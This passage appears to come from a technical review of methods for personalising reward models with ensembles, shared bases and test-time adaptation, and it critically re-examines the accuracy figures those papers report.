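Averaging the probabilities inside the logarithm allows heads to disagree. Suppose two equally weighted heads give the chosen response probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If each head had its own Bradley-Terry loss, as in HyRe, the gradient would push up the first head's score difference with a strength of 0.1 and the second head's with a strength of 0.9. Under the mixture loss, the strength is 0.09 for both. A comparison that the first head already predicts well therefore changes the second head little, so the second head can continue to fit the choices of people who prefer the other response.

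Shen and colleagues trained MiCRo on three datasets. One, preference-700K, combines comparisons from several sources. The other two, HelpSteer2 and RPR, contain judgements of responses on several attributes, such as verbosity or humour. Shen and colleagues turned each attribute's judgements into comparisons, dropped the pairs on which all attributes agreed, and mixed the rest without attribute labels. They then trained 5 heads on the remaining 23,500 comparisons from HelpSteer2 and 10 heads on the remaining 5,800 from RPR. The hidden groups in HelpSteer2 and RPR are therefore attributes rather than people, and the filtering made conflict more common than it would be in ordinary data.

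The trained heads still need matching to users. In a second stage, the router also reads a sentence of context, such as a request for clear and easy-to-follow instructions. Shen and colleagues tune it on 50 comparisons per attribute, using the Hedge algorithm, a standard rule for weighting a set of experts by their past losses. For each comparison, it computes target weights

target_k ∝ f_k · exp(−loss_k/τ),

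where f_k is the router's current weight and loss_k is head k's loss on that comparison. The router then learns to predict the targets from the prompt and the context. A new user supplies a stated criterion instead of labelled pairs.

MiCRo's formula is close to HyRe's, but its temperature is much lower, at 0.001 on HelpSteer2 and 0.0001 on RPR, compared with HyRe's default of 1. If two heads give the chosen response probabilities of 0.90 and 0.89, one update at τ = 0.001 multiplies the first head's weight relative to the second's by about 70,000. Nearly every comparison therefore puts almost all the weight on a single head, and any blending has to come from the router averaging over similar prompts and contexts.

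MiCRo also averages the heads' probabilities, whereas the other methods here add up scores. This prevents one head with a huge score difference from dominating, but the averaged preferences may not form a consistent ranking. Suppose three equally weighted heads rank responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, each with near certainty. The averaged probabilities then favor A over B, B over C and C over A, each at about 2/3. Best-of-N needs a score for each response, so a developer would have to use a weighted sum of scores or choose a voting rule.

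### What pooled comparisons can reveal

A mixture can't fit pooled data on any single pair better than one reward model can. In the earlier 60/40 case, the best prediction for either is 0.6, so the evidence for separate groups has to come from patterns across pairs.

Suppose responses differ only in length, 60% of people always choose the longer one, and 40% always choose the shorter. The longer response then wins 60% of the time whether it is 100 words longer or 1,000. A single linear head can't reproduce this, because its predicted probability rises with the difference in length. Two strongly opposed heads with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 fit it almost perfectly, so training can find the two groups without knowing who made each choice.

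That evidence is a failure of the single Bradley-Terry model, which can also fail when people don't form opposed groups. If everyone wavered between the two responses, and wavered just as much when their lengths differed by 100 words as by 1,000, the pooled data would look the same as data from two opposed groups. Fitting the mixture would again produce two groups, though neither exists. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) describes a related ambiguity, because disagreement may reflect lasting differences between people or may come from people who have no preference but must choose a response.

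Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds within each group, pooled comparisons don't always determine the groups. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) reports that Zhao and Xia constructed different mixtures that produce the same pairwise probabilities. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (2022) examines whether such exceptions have measure zero when there are two types of user, each with its own score for every item. According to *Recent advances*, they do if there are at least five items and the data cover every pair. Preference datasets, however, often have only two responses per prompt. MiCRo's heads connect different prompts through a shared representation, which may provide the structure needed to identify the groups, but its theorem doesn't address whether training recovers them.

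Richer labels can help. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, Chidambaram and colleagues argue for ternary feedback because two-way choices can mix up subgroups in ways that no analysis can undo without further assumptions. Tagging comparisons by user is another remedy, since the earlier result that comparisons can't reveal users' average reward, which *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) also proves, concerns anonymous comparisons.

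### A shared basis learned from tagged comparisons

Three groups proposed almost the same tagged-data design at about the same time: Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, and Barreto and colleagues, whose method is called a reward-feature model. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues is known as PReF. In all three, user u's reward is

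r_u(x,y) = w_u · φ(x,y),

where φ now stands for a short list of K learned scores, the shared basis, and w_u is a list of K weights for that user. Training adjusts the basis and all the training users' weights together to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss on each person's own choices.

The idea comes from recommender systems. Preferences can be arranged in a table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of responses, where each cell holds the log-odds that the user prefers the first response. Most cells are empty because each user has judged only a few pairs. If K basis functions explain everyone's tastes, every row is a weighted sum of the same K rows. A few filled cells are then enough to estimate a user's weights, which can be used to calculate the empty cells.

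PReF computes its starting values from this table with singular value decomposition, which finds the K patterns that best reproduce the observed choices. It then refines the starting values by maximum likelihood. Shenfeld and colleagues found that random starting values made training unstable, because the model multiplies the basis by the weights and the loss has many local minima.

The basis functions don't have fixed meanings, because any invertible mixing of them can be offset in the user weights. For example, a user with weights of 2 on thoroughness t and 1 on friendliness f gets the same rewards from a basis of t + f and t − f with weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Shenfeld and colleagues penalise large user weights, which fixes the scale but still allows rotations. Developers therefore can't assume that a learned head measures one nameable quality, as they can with a head trained on helpfulness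 ratings.

LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and to sum to 1, which rules out many but not all of these alternatives. In the question about leaves, suppose every training user falls between the heads (2, 1) and (1, 2). The wider pair (3, 0) and (0, 3) can represent all of them equally well, since (2, 1) is two thirds of the first plus one third of the second. Only the wider pair can represent a new user who cares about nothing but friendliness. Both pairs have the same training loss, so minimizing it does not favor the basis with better coverage.

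The methods also differ in how much of the network they train. In their LoRe experiments, Bose and colleagues train only a linear layer on frozen 4,096-entry representations, but they also describe versions that use a small nonlinear network or adjust earlier layers. Barreto and colleagues train their 2-billion-parameter backbone along with the basis, so the representation itself can adapt to differences between raters.

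### How many raters, and how many labels from each

Barreto and colleagues analyse how to spend a fixed labelling budget. For m raters with n comparisons each, they bound the gap between a model's loss on the training data and its loss on the whole population. The leading part of the bound grows with the square root of

(A/n + B)/m,

where A is how much the loss varies between one person's comparisons and B is how much the average loss varies between people. With 1,000 comparisons, 20 raters labelling 50 pairs each give A/1000 + B/20. If 1,000 raters label one pair each, this falls to A/1000 + B/1000. More labels from the same people never remove the B term, so the bound favours as many raters as possible.

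Collecting only one comparison per rater can't be good advice, because the rater tags would then not link any comparisons, and the data would be pooled comparisons again. The bound measures how misleading the training loss can be, not whether a rater's weights can be estimated. Existing datasets vary widely in the number of comparisons per rater. Bose and colleagues trained on 20 annotators with 100 or 150 comparisons each for summaries of Reddit posts, and on 643 people with an average of 3.84 comparisons each for PRISM, a dataset of conversations with participants from 75 countries.

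### Fitting a new user's weights

After training, all three methods freeze the basis and choose the new user's weights to minimise the loss of the combined reward on that user's labels. HyRe instead evaluates each head separately, so it gradually assigns the user who values thoroughness and friendliness equally to one of two heads. The three methods can fit this user because the even mixture has a low loss. The fit is a convex problem, so any local minimum is also a global minimum.

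With very few labels, however, the constraints on the weights matter a great deal. Suppose a user has labelled one pair, and three of LoRe's heads favour the chosen response by 0.5, 0.6 and −0.2. The loss falls as the weighted sum of these numbers rises, so the exact solution gives the second head a weight of 1 and the others 0. HyRe would spread the weight much more evenly, giving 0.42 to each of the two heads that favoured the chosen response and 0.16 to the third.

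Reward-feature models have no limits on the weights. With 32 features and ten labels, some set of weights will almost always fit every label, and scaling up those weights lowers the loss further. No finite solution exists, so the result depends on when the optimiser stops or on a penalty. PReF includes a penalty on large weights, which gives one finite solution. Both methods also allow negative weights, so they can represent a user who dislikes what a basis function rewards.

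PReF also chooses its questions. It keeps a matrix that records how much the answers so far reveal about each direction in the space of weights:

H = Σ_s σ′(w·d_s) d_s d_sᵀ + βI.

Here d_s is the difference in basis scores between the two responses in question s, σ′ is the slope of σ, and β is the strength of the penalty. The next question should use a pair whose difference d makes dᵀH⁻¹d as large as possible. Suppose a user has judged four pairs that differ by 1 in thoroughness but not in friendliness, and the model's predicted probabilities are still near 50%. With β = 0.1, H is 4 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 1.1 for thoroughness and 0.1 for friendliness, so the next pair should differ in friendliness. PReF uses guided generation to write such a pair instead of searching a pool for one. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 questions are enough.

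PAL and VPL, two earlier methods often used as baselines for these, represent the user differently. As Bose and colleagues describe them, PAL places each user at a point in a learned space by mixing a few prototype points, and its main version scores responses by their distance from the user's point. VPL uses an encoder network to turn the user's comparisons into a code, which a shared reward network takes as an extra input.

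### Uncertainty about the user

An exact fit to a few labels does not show how reliable the weights are. VRF, the method Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) present in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, represents each user by a probability distribution instead of a single point. It also trains on tagged comparisons.

In VRF, an encoder turns each of the user's comparisons into a Gaussian distribution, whose mean estimates the user's taste and whose variance measures how uncertain that estimate is. VRF then multiplies these distributions together, which averages the means and gives more weight to those with lower variance. In one dimension, means of 1 and 3 with variances of 1 and 4 combine to a mean of 1.4 and a variance of 0.8.

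Each of the K basis functions has its own learned Gaussian in the same space. The user's weights depend on how close the user's distribution is to each of these:

w_k ∝ exp(−W_k²/τ), with W_k² = (‖μ_u − μ_k‖² + ‖s_u − s_k‖²)/D.

Here μ and s are the means and standard deviations of user u and basis function k, and D is the number of dimensions. A new user's comparisons are passed through the encoder once, with no optimisation. Because the encoder is trained on many users, it can use common patterns of taste that would be missed by fitting each person separately.

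During training, VRF also makes less confident predictions on pairs where the heads disagree. If two equally weighted heads give reward differences of 3 and −1 between the chosen and rejected responses, the mean is 1 and the variance is 4. VRF divides the mean by √(1 + π·4/8), or about 1.6, which lowers the predicted probability that the chosen response is preferred from 73% to 65%. Because the divisor is always positive, it doesn't change which response ranks higher for a given set of head weights.

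Lee, Kweon and colleagues want the uncertainty to be greater for people whose choices are inconsistent in style, but the way they combine the Gaussians doesn't achieve this. The combined variance depends only on the separate variances, so two Gaussians with means of 5 and −5 and variances of 1 give a variance of 0.5, as they would if their means were identical. The conflict moves the combined mean to 0, which may spread the weights more evenly. If all the basis distributions have the same standard deviations, the term ‖s_u − s_k‖² is the same for every k and cancels, so the user's uncertainty doesn't affect the weights. VRF starts from a distribution over tastes but, like the other methods, ends with one fixed list of weights.

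### Learning where to start

In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) keep the shared basis and train the starting point for each user's weights. Their method, Meta Reward Modeling (MRM), treats each user as a task and builds on model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains parameters to work well after a small adjustment to a new task.

MRM divides each training user's comparisons into a small support set and a larger query set, with 10% and 90% of the data. Starting from shared weights w₀, it takes a gradient step on the support set:

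w_u = w₀ − α∇L(w₀; support set).

Training then measures the loss of w_u on the query set and adjusts both w₀ and the basis functions to reduce it. This favors a starting point from which one step lowers the loss, rather than one that is just good on average. A new user's weights are computed with one or a few steps of the same kind.

For example, let w₀ be (0.5, 0.5), and suppose the first basis function scores the chosen response 2 points above the rejected one, while the second scores it 1 point below. The combined difference is 0.5, so the predicted probability of the user's choice is 62%. With α = 0.1, one step changes the weights to about (0.58, 0.46) and raises the difference to 0.69. MRM sets no limits on the weights, but staying close to w₀ restrains them much as a penalty would.

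The adjustment in the experiments seems very small. On PRISM, Cai and colleagues take one step per user with the Adam optimiser and a learning rate of 0.001. Adam's first step changes each parameter by roughly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. If new users also get one such step, their weights differ from the shared starting point by about 0.001 each. That can reverse a ranking only if the two responses were almost tied or the basis functions produce very large scores, which might result from training. It is therefore important to check how much of MRM's performance comes from adapting to the user and how much from a better shared reward.

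MRM usually has two basis functions, and Cai and colleagues saw no clear benefit from more. With two, each user's ranking depends on a single quantity, the direction of the pair (w₁, w₂), because multiplying both weights by the same positive number leaves every ranking unchanged.

MRM also gives more influence to users whose choices it predicts badly. It multiplies each user's query loss by σ((loss − threshold)/γ), with the threshold set so that about half the users in a batch lie above it. Batches contain two users and γ is 0.5. If the users' losses are 0.8 and 0.4 and the threshold is 0.6, the multipliers are 0.60 and 0.40, so the emphasis on the harder user is mild, at 1.5 times the other's multiplier. It may also be misplaced, because users who choose erratically have high losses too, and no set of weights would predict their choices well.

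The emphasis on the harder user is therefore mild. It may also be misplaced, because a user who chooses erratically also has a high loss, and no set of weights would predict their choices well.

### The methods compared

| Method | Training data | Heads | How a new user gets weights | Constraint on weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyRe | Pooled | Trained network plus frozen random network | Error counts on labelled pairs | Non-negative, sum to 1 |
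| DRMs | Pooled | 50 principal directions and their negatives | Average losses on labelled pairs | Non-negative, sum to 1, but opposite heads allow either sign |
| MiCRo | Pooled, plus 50 pairs per attribute with a stated criterion | Linear heads of a mixture model | Router reads the prompt and a stated criterion | Non-negative, sum to 1 |
| LoRe | Tagged by user | Shared basis, linear in the experiments | Minimises the mixture's loss on labelled pairs | Non-negative, sum to 1 |
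| PReF | Tagged by user | Shared basis from a neural network | Logistic regression on chosen questions | Any sign, with a penalty on size |
| Reward-feature models | Tagged by user | Shared basis, trained with the backbone | Logistic regression on labelled pairs | None |
| VRF | Tagged by user | Shared basis, each function paired with a Gaussian | One pass of labelled pairs through an encoder | Non-negative, sum to 1 |
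| MRM | Tagged by user | Shared basis, usually two functions | One or a few gradient steps from a learned start | None |

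## Accuracy of adapted ensembles compared with single reward models

Most tests of adapted ensembles measure pairwise accuracy, the share of a target user's or task's comparisons in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The ensembles usually beat single-head reward models on this measure. However, the ensemble is normally given a few labels from the target while the single-head model is given none, so part of the lead may come from the extra labels.

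### HyRe on RewardBench

Lee and colleagues added 100 heads to each of three finished reward models and set the head weights separately for each subset of RewardBench. In the table, "hindsight" means weights fitted to the test labels, which gives an upper limit on the accuracy that reweighting can reach. Each model's first row gives the reported overall accuracy, and its second row gives the mean of the four reported category scores (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning), which is how RewardBench normally computes its overall score.

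| Reward model | One head | Equal weights | 1 label | 5 labels | 10 labels | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 2B, reported | 84.5 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 86.4 | 87.2 | 90.0 |
| Category mean | 84.5 | 83.8 | 84.5 | 85.9 | 86.3 | 89.9 |
| Gemma 2, 2B, reported | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| Category mean | 88.4 | 86.7 | 85.4 | 87.7 | 89.3 | 93.3 |
| Skywork, 8B, reported | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |
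| Category mean | 93.2 | 93.0 | 93.4 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 96.9 |

According to the abstract, HyRe surpasses state-of-the-art reward models at both sizes with as few as five labels per target. At 2B, the claim depends on a lead of 0.1 points (88.5 to 88.4), and the two figures don't seem to be the same kind of average. The original reward model's 88.4 is its category mean, while the ensemble's 88.5 is 0.8 points above its own category mean. When category means are compared, the ensemble is 0.7 points behind the original model after five labels and about 0.9 points ahead after ten. The body of the paper extends the claim to "1-5" labels, but with one label this ensemble is behind on either average.

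The 8B result is more reliable because the single-head figure in that row uses the same average as the others. Using ten labels per subset raises accuracy by one point, which removes about a seventh of the errors.

Whether the adapted 8-billion-parameter ensemble's score of 94.2 counts as state of the art depends on the date of comparison. The later Skywork-Reward-V2, a plain Bradley-Terry model of the same size, scores 96.4 without target labels. In the original comparison, the ensemble scored slightly below two much larger models, a 70-billion-parameter model at 95.1 and a 27-billion-parameter one at 94.3 (both category means).

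The gains are also uneven across categories. With ten labels, the Gemma 2 ensemble scores 3.4 points higher than the original model on Chat and 2.3 points higher on Reasoning, but 2.5 points lower on Chat Hard, which uses deliberately tricky pairs. The older Gemma ensemble loses 2.7 points on Chat Hard.

Equal weights never beat the original model, which supports Lee and colleagues' view that the gains don't come from averaging alone. Averaging more heads still improves the ensemble's accuracy. In a test on ten RewardBench subsets, five heads picked at random from the 100 reached 89.9% with equal weights, and all 100 reached 92.4%. Twenty labels then raised the full ensemble to 93.7%. The extra heads therefore added 2.5 points, about twice the 1.3 points from the labels, presumably because averaging cancels the heads' frozen random parts. If so, most of the heads serve to offset a loss of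 accuracy caused by the ensemble's own design.

### Subsets that follow a simple rule

RewardBench's subsets are groups of test prompts, not people, and some follow rules that a few labels can reveal. The better response refuses the request in DoNotAnswer and answers it in the harmless part of XSTest. An unadapted reward model has to judge from each prompt whether a refusal is appropriate, but an ensemble with five labels from DoNotAnswer only needs to find heads that score refusals higher. Those heads would do badly on the harmless XSTest prompts, but the ensemble gets new labels and different weights for that subset.

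Something similar probably explains the 26-point jump on the mathematics subset in the mixed-label test. People wrote the correct solutions in this subset and a language model wrote the faulty ones, so a head can get nearly every pair right by recognising the human style, without checking the proofs, which a network can't learn to do from a handful of labels.

This is legitimate, since a real user's labels also carry information about what kind of requests that user makes. But the comparison with an unadapted model is lopsided, because the adapted ensemble has both the labels and the identity of the subset each test pair comes from. A single-head model might also gain a good deal from one extra number per subset, such as a bonus for refusals set from the same five labels. Lee and colleagues didn't test anything like that.

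### The 32 personalisation tasks

According to the abstract, HyRe improves reward model accuracy by 20% across 32 personalisation tasks. The 20% figure doesn't appear again in the paper, which shows the task results as plots and doesn't specify whether the improvement is relative or in percentage points.

The tasks come from four collections. Elix has answers to questions written for five education levels, from elementary school to expert. PERSONA has 200 comparisons for each of ten invented people, and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data provide two more tasks. If each education level counts as one task, the remaining 15 are RewardBench subsets, which mostly test correctness and safety. Accuracy on the RewardBench subsets started too close to 100% to have gained 20% on average. The improvement must therefore come mainly from Elix and PERSONA, where the preferences are synthetic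 and, for personas such as a one-year-old boy, could not have come from real users.

The plots support the weaker claim that, averaged over each collection, the ensemble with equal weights starts out less accurate than the original reward model and overtakes it after one to five labels.

Anthropic's data give a cleaner test of conflicting preferences, because Lee and colleagues print the numbers:

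| Model | Accuracy on helpfulness | Accuracy on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward model | 68.0 | 52.2 |
| Ensemble, equal weights | 66.3 | 50.9 |
| HyRe with helpfulness labels | 68.4 | 51.2 |
| HyRe with harmlessness labels | 64.2 | 57.7 |
| Fine-tuned on helpfulness | 73.0 | 32.6 |
| Fine-tuned on harmlessness | 32.1 | 73.3 |

Adapting the ensemble with harmlessness labels lowered helpfulness accuracy by 2.1 points relative to the equal-weight ensemble and 3.8 points relative to the original model. Adapting it with helpfulness labels lowered harmlessness accuracy by about a point relative to the original model. The table therefore supports the text's claim that adapting to one goal "retains or slightly improves performance" on the other only for helpfulness labels, and only in comparison with the equal-weight ensemble.

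That loss of accuracy is not a failing in a system that gives each user separate weights, because a user who wants harmlessness never sees the helpfulness score. How far the weights can move the ensemble towards a target matters more. The model fine-tuned for helpfulness is right on only a third of the harmlessness pairs, so the two goals conflict directly. Fine-tuning for harmlessness gains 21 points over the original model, while HyRe gains 5.5, about a quarter as much. For helpfulness, HyRe gains 0.4 of a possible 5 points. But the fine-tuned models learned from whole training sets, so their results show what the backbone can express rather than what it could learn from a few labels.

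### Decomposed heads and random heads

Luo and colleagues compared several kinds of head on the same frozen backbones. Their own ensemble uses DRMs, which are principal components of response differences. The Shared-Base ensemble follows HyRe's design, and a third has untrained heads with random weights. Each ensemble had 100 heads and received the same labels from the test data, 15 for each RewardBench category or 5 for each RPR attribute. An RPR attribute is a stated criterion, such as humour or scientific rigour, that decides which response is better. Luo and colleagues trained the single head on the same 550,000 comparisons as the DRMs but gave it no labels from the test data.

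| Heads | RewardBench, 2B | RPR, 2B | RewardBench, 8B | RPR, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single head | 73.3 | 71.4 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Shared-Base | 74.0 | 72.1 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| Random, uniform | 78.7 | 84.8 | 85.7 | 82.3 |
| Random, Gaussian | 78.6 | 77.1 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| DRMs | **81.4** | **90.0** | **88.5** | **93.1** |

The Shared-Base ensemble hardly differs from the single head, and its accuracy was the same across 20 adaptation sets, which suggests that its heads had collapsed.

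At 2B, 100 random heads with five labels per attribute beat a single head trained on 550,000 comparisons by 13 points on RPR. The random heads contain no information about anyone's preferences, so their gain over the trained head comes from the target labels and the backbone's representation. The DRMs and random heads used the same labels, so comparing them measures what the decomposition adds more fairly than comparing the DRMs with the single head. The DRMs lead the better set of random heads by 2.7 points on RewardBench and 5.2 on RPR at 2B, and by 1.7 and 5.6 at 8B. These gains are solid, though at 2B they are roughly a third of the DRMs' lead over the single head.

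At 8B, the DRMs score higher overall than the single head on RewardBench only because of Chat Hard, where their accuracy is 75.5%, compared with 68.4% for the single head. They are slightly less accurate in the other three categories.

Luo and colleagues also used a 9-billion-parameter language model that had never been trained as a reward model. With this model, the single head's accuracy was 75.9% on RewardBench and 74.6% on RPR, and the DRMs raised it to 83.0% and 79.6%, relative gains of about 9% and 7%. The paper gives these gains as 7.8% and 26%, but those are the relative gains over the random heads.

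The single heads in this test are weak for their size, so an ensemble can improve on them a great deal and still be a worse choice than a good single-head model. The older Gemma reward model in HyRe's experiments scores 84.5 on RewardBench with one head and no target labels, which is higher than the 2B DRMs score with 60 labels. The gap is wider at 8B, with 93.2 for the single-head model and 88.5 for the DRM.

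The adapted DRM head is close to the user's mean chosen-minus-rejected vector, so a simple control would be to compute that vector from the same five labels and use it as a single personal head, or add it to the trained head. If this did as well as the DRMs, the 100 heads would be an indirect way of computing the vector.

### How MiCRo's lead depends on training data

Shen and colleagues tested MiCRo, the mixture of Bradley-Terry models, with a frozen 3-billion-parameter backbone. On HelpSteer2, MiCRo improved modestly on the single head, with an average accuracy of 78.3% over five attributes compared with 76.3%. With an 8B backbone, MiCRo averaged 75.6% and the single head 74.7%. On RPR, which has nine attributes, MiCRo averaged 82.2% and the single head 65.9%.

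That gap of 16 points looks like strong evidence against single scores. The single head was right on only 33% of pairs about scientific rigour and 42% of pairs about factual accuracy, well below chance, and on 87% about linguistic creativity. It had learned one side of a conflict and applied it everywhere, as the theory predicts. But the single head in this case had trained only on RPR's comparisons, which the researchers had filtered for conflict. Trained on other data, the same design does far better on the same test:

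| Training data | Single head | MiCRo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RPR | 65.9 | 82.2 | 16.2 |
| HelpSteer2 | 77.5 | 81.3 | 3.8 |
| preference-700K | 80.0 | 81.1 | 1.0 |

A single head trained on preference-700K is right on 93% of the pairs about scientific rigour. Changing the single head's training data therefore recovers most of MiCRo's gain, and the mixture adds about a point when the data are broad. ArmoRM, an 8B model not adapted to RPR, reached 84.0%, above the 3B MiCRo and just below the 8B MiCRo's 84.4%.

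MiCRo also trained its router on 450 comparisons from RPR with the criterion written out, but didn't train the single head on them. Showing that the mixture is needed would require also training a single head on these comparisons, with the criterion in the prompt.

In the most informative comparison, Shen and colleagues applied HyRe's reweighting to both HyRe-style heads and MiCRo's heads, with 16 test labels per attribute in each case. On RPR, the HyRe-style heads reached 68.2% and MiCRo's reached 89.7%. On HelpSteer2, they reached 73.3% and 78.8%. HyRe's HelpSteer2 result was worse than the single head's, even though the single head used no target labels. What the heads have learned matters more than the weighting rule. MiCRo's heads also did better with 16 labels than with the router, which suggests that a short written criterion carries less usable information than a few labeled choices.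 The router's advantage is that a new user doesn't have to label anything.

### When the inputs change and the standard stays the same

HyRe's results under covariate shift are mixed. In Camelyon17, part of the WILDS collection of real distribution shifts, a network must find tumours in tissue images from a hospital not included in the training data. A single network reached 70.3% accuracy, an equally weighted ensemble 71.5%, and HyRe 75.2%. The standard deviations are between 3 and 6 points, so the gain is suggestive at best. HyRe also had labelled images from the new hospital, which the other methods did not.

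On four other WILDS datasets, reweighting changed nothing beyond a tenth of a point:

| Dataset | Task | Measure | Equal weights | HyRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments | Toxic comments | Accuracy, worst group | 58.1 | 58.1 |
| Amazon | Star ratings from reviews | Accuracy, 10th percentile | 54.2 | 54.2 |
| FMoW | Land use from satellite images | Accuracy, worst region | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| iWildCam | Animals in camera traps | Macro F1 | 30.9 | 31.0 |

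Lee and colleagues offer two explanations. In the main text, they suggest that these shifts are structural, so the heads may be unable to express the right function. In the appendix, they suggest that some of the shifts leave the task no more ambiguous than the training data did, in which case the heads wouldn't disagree in a useful way. More varied heads could help in the first case but not in the second. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

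The Amazon test set consists of reviews by people who weren't in the training data. Reviewers differ in how harshly they rate, so this shift involves individual standards. But HyRe drew its labels from the test set as a whole and used the same weights for every reviewer. Separate weights for each reviewer might have worked better.

Reweighting did reduce error in a milder test on three small regression datasets, where the test data came from the extremes of the input range. Error fell by 4 to 6% on one dataset and by about 1% or less on the other two.

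### Fine-tuning and prompting with the same labels

The cleanest way to correct for unequal labels is to give a single model the same labels. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a network on 4, 8, 16 or 32 labelled images from Camelyon17's new hospital. HyRe did better with 4 and 8 labels, but fine-tuning overtook it as the number grew. A synthetic classification task showed the same pattern. This is expected, because choosing among 100 existing functions makes overfitting unlikely but limits how much the model can adapt.

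The HyRe paper cites these results, along with the helpfulness and harmlessness table, as evidence that reweighting beats fine-tuning when labels are scarce. The table doesn't support this, because its fine-tuned models had full training sets and scored highest on their own targets. So for preferences, the task HyRe is meant for, no one has published a comparison with fine-tuning on the same five or ten labels.

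Lee and colleagues tested prompting by putting the labelled comparisons into the prompts of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B, and asking each model to judge new pairs.

| Judge | DoNotAnswer, 0 labels | 10 labels | Refusals, 0 labels | 10 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 44.4 | 64.7 | 79.4 | 82.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 46.6 | 63.4 | 61.6 | 72.2 |
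| HyRe on an 8B model | **58.6** | **71.3** | **88.9** | **95.2** |

HyRe is more accurate than both prompted judges throughout, but the gains on DoNotAnswer don't support the paper's conclusion that it uses examples more efficiently. Ten labels add 20 points to GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, 17 to Llama's and 13 to HyRe's. HyRe is ahead because it starts from a network already trained to judge responses. Prompting is less dependable, though, as Llama's accuracy on refusals fell from 82.4% with one example to 72.2% with ten and 44.4% with twenty. Both judges are also old, small models, so the comparison is weak evidence of how a current language model would use ten examples.

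### Adapting one reward model at test time

A more demanding rival appeared in September 2026. P-TTT, the method with which Wang and colleagues write a user's choices directly into a reward model, works on the matrix W at the output of selected layers. For every labelled pair i, the network reads both responses, and the activations at their last tokens give two lists of numbers, k_i⁺ for the chosen response and k_i⁻ for the rejected one. The user's matrix is then

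W_user = W + η Σ_i v(k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)ᵀ,

where η is a step size and v is a direction derived from the reward head's own weights. The system needs no backpropagation at this stage. When it later scores a response with activations k, the score changes in proportion to Σ_i (k_i⁺ − k_i⁻)·k, at least in the simplified case of a single layer.

In the example about leaves, suppose the activations are the two earlier numbers for thoroughness and friendliness, and the scale of the update is 1. A user prefers the friendly response B (0.4, 0.8) to the thorough response A (0.9, 0.2), so the difference, B minus A, is (−0.5, 0.6). The shared head (2, 1) scores A at 2.0 and B at 1.6. The correction lowers A's score by 0.33 and raises B's by 0.28, so B now leads by 1.88 to 1.67. One label has reversed the ranking, and the scores of similar responses to other questions will shift in the same direction.

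In this simplified form, P-TTT adds the sum of the user's chosen-minus-rejected vectors to a shared reward head. The DRMs approximate nearly the same vector using a hundred heads. The main difference is that P-TTT trains the whole network beforehand to make that vector useful, while the DRMs use the existing representation unchanged.

Wang and colleagues gave each method the same four labelled pairs per user. UF-P-2 has two kinds of constructed user and UF-P-4 has four, and each kind cares about one quality, such as honesty. PersonalLLM has 120 simulated users, whose preferences are different weighted sums of the scores from ten existing reward models. Each cell shows accuracy with a 0.5-billion-parameter backbone, then with a 1-billion-parameter backbone.

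| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, no user labels | 49.9 / 49.9 | 58.4 / 58.5 | 48.8 / 50.0 |
| Labels in the input | 53.3 / 51.9 | 60.5 / 60.1 | 51.1 / 56.0 |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6 / 70.7 | 59.4 / 62.3 | 58.2 / 57.4 |
| P-TTT | **75.4 / 74.5** | **64.0 / 64.6** | **61.3 / 62.5** |

The ensemble is Meta Reward Modeling (MRM) with two basis functions. MRM easily beats the model without user labels on UF-P-2 and PersonalLLM, but P-TTT beats MRM in all six cells, by 2.3 to 5.9 points. P-TTT's lead on PersonalLLM is surprising because the users' preferences in that dataset are constructed as weighted sums of rewards, the structure that an ensemble assumes. However, two basis functions can't represent ten reward models, and four labels wouldn't be enough to set ten weights.

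The adapted model also responds properly to the direction of the past choices. When researchers reversed enough past labels to imply the opposite answer, P-TTT changed 78% of its previously correct predictions, while the models with labels in their input changed 14%.

Some of P-TTT's lead may not come from how the methods adapt. P-TTT trains every parameter of its backbone on the personalised task, whereas MRM, as its developers ran it, trains small functions on fixed embeddings. The test also omits HyRe and DRMs. It reports that fine-tuning for each user is 6 to 10 times slower than P-TTT, but doesn't report the accuracy of that fine-tuning. The backbones are very small by 2026 standards. Still, this is the closest to a fair comparison so far, because both methods had the same number of labels, and the single adapted model was more accurate.

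### Real annotators

Tests with constructed users may overstate how much adaptation helps in practice, because real people agree with each other much more than these users do. On UF-P-2, a model without user labels is right half the time, as one would expect if the two kinds of user disagree on almost every test pair.

Cai and colleagues tested MRM and several rivals on two datasets with real annotators. From PRISM they took 1,287 people with about six conversations each, and from a set of Reddit summaries 40 people with thousands of comparisons each. Half of the people in each dataset served as new users. For the Reddit data, the researchers trained on 100 or 150 comparisons from each of the other people, and each new user supplied 50. These are the accuracies for new users:

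| Method | PRISM | Reddit, 100 | Reddit, 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward, as released | 59.5 | 62.6 | 62.6 |
| One Bradley-Terry model trained on the dataset | 64.2 | 67.8 | 68.2 |
| PAL | 61.4 | 65.9 | 66.7 |
| VPL | 64.0 | 67.7 | 67.9 |
| LoRe | 63.1 | 68.6 | 68.8 |
| MRM, same embeddings | 64.9 | 69.0 | 69.5 |
| MRM, newer embeddings | **65.2** | **69.6** | **69.8** |

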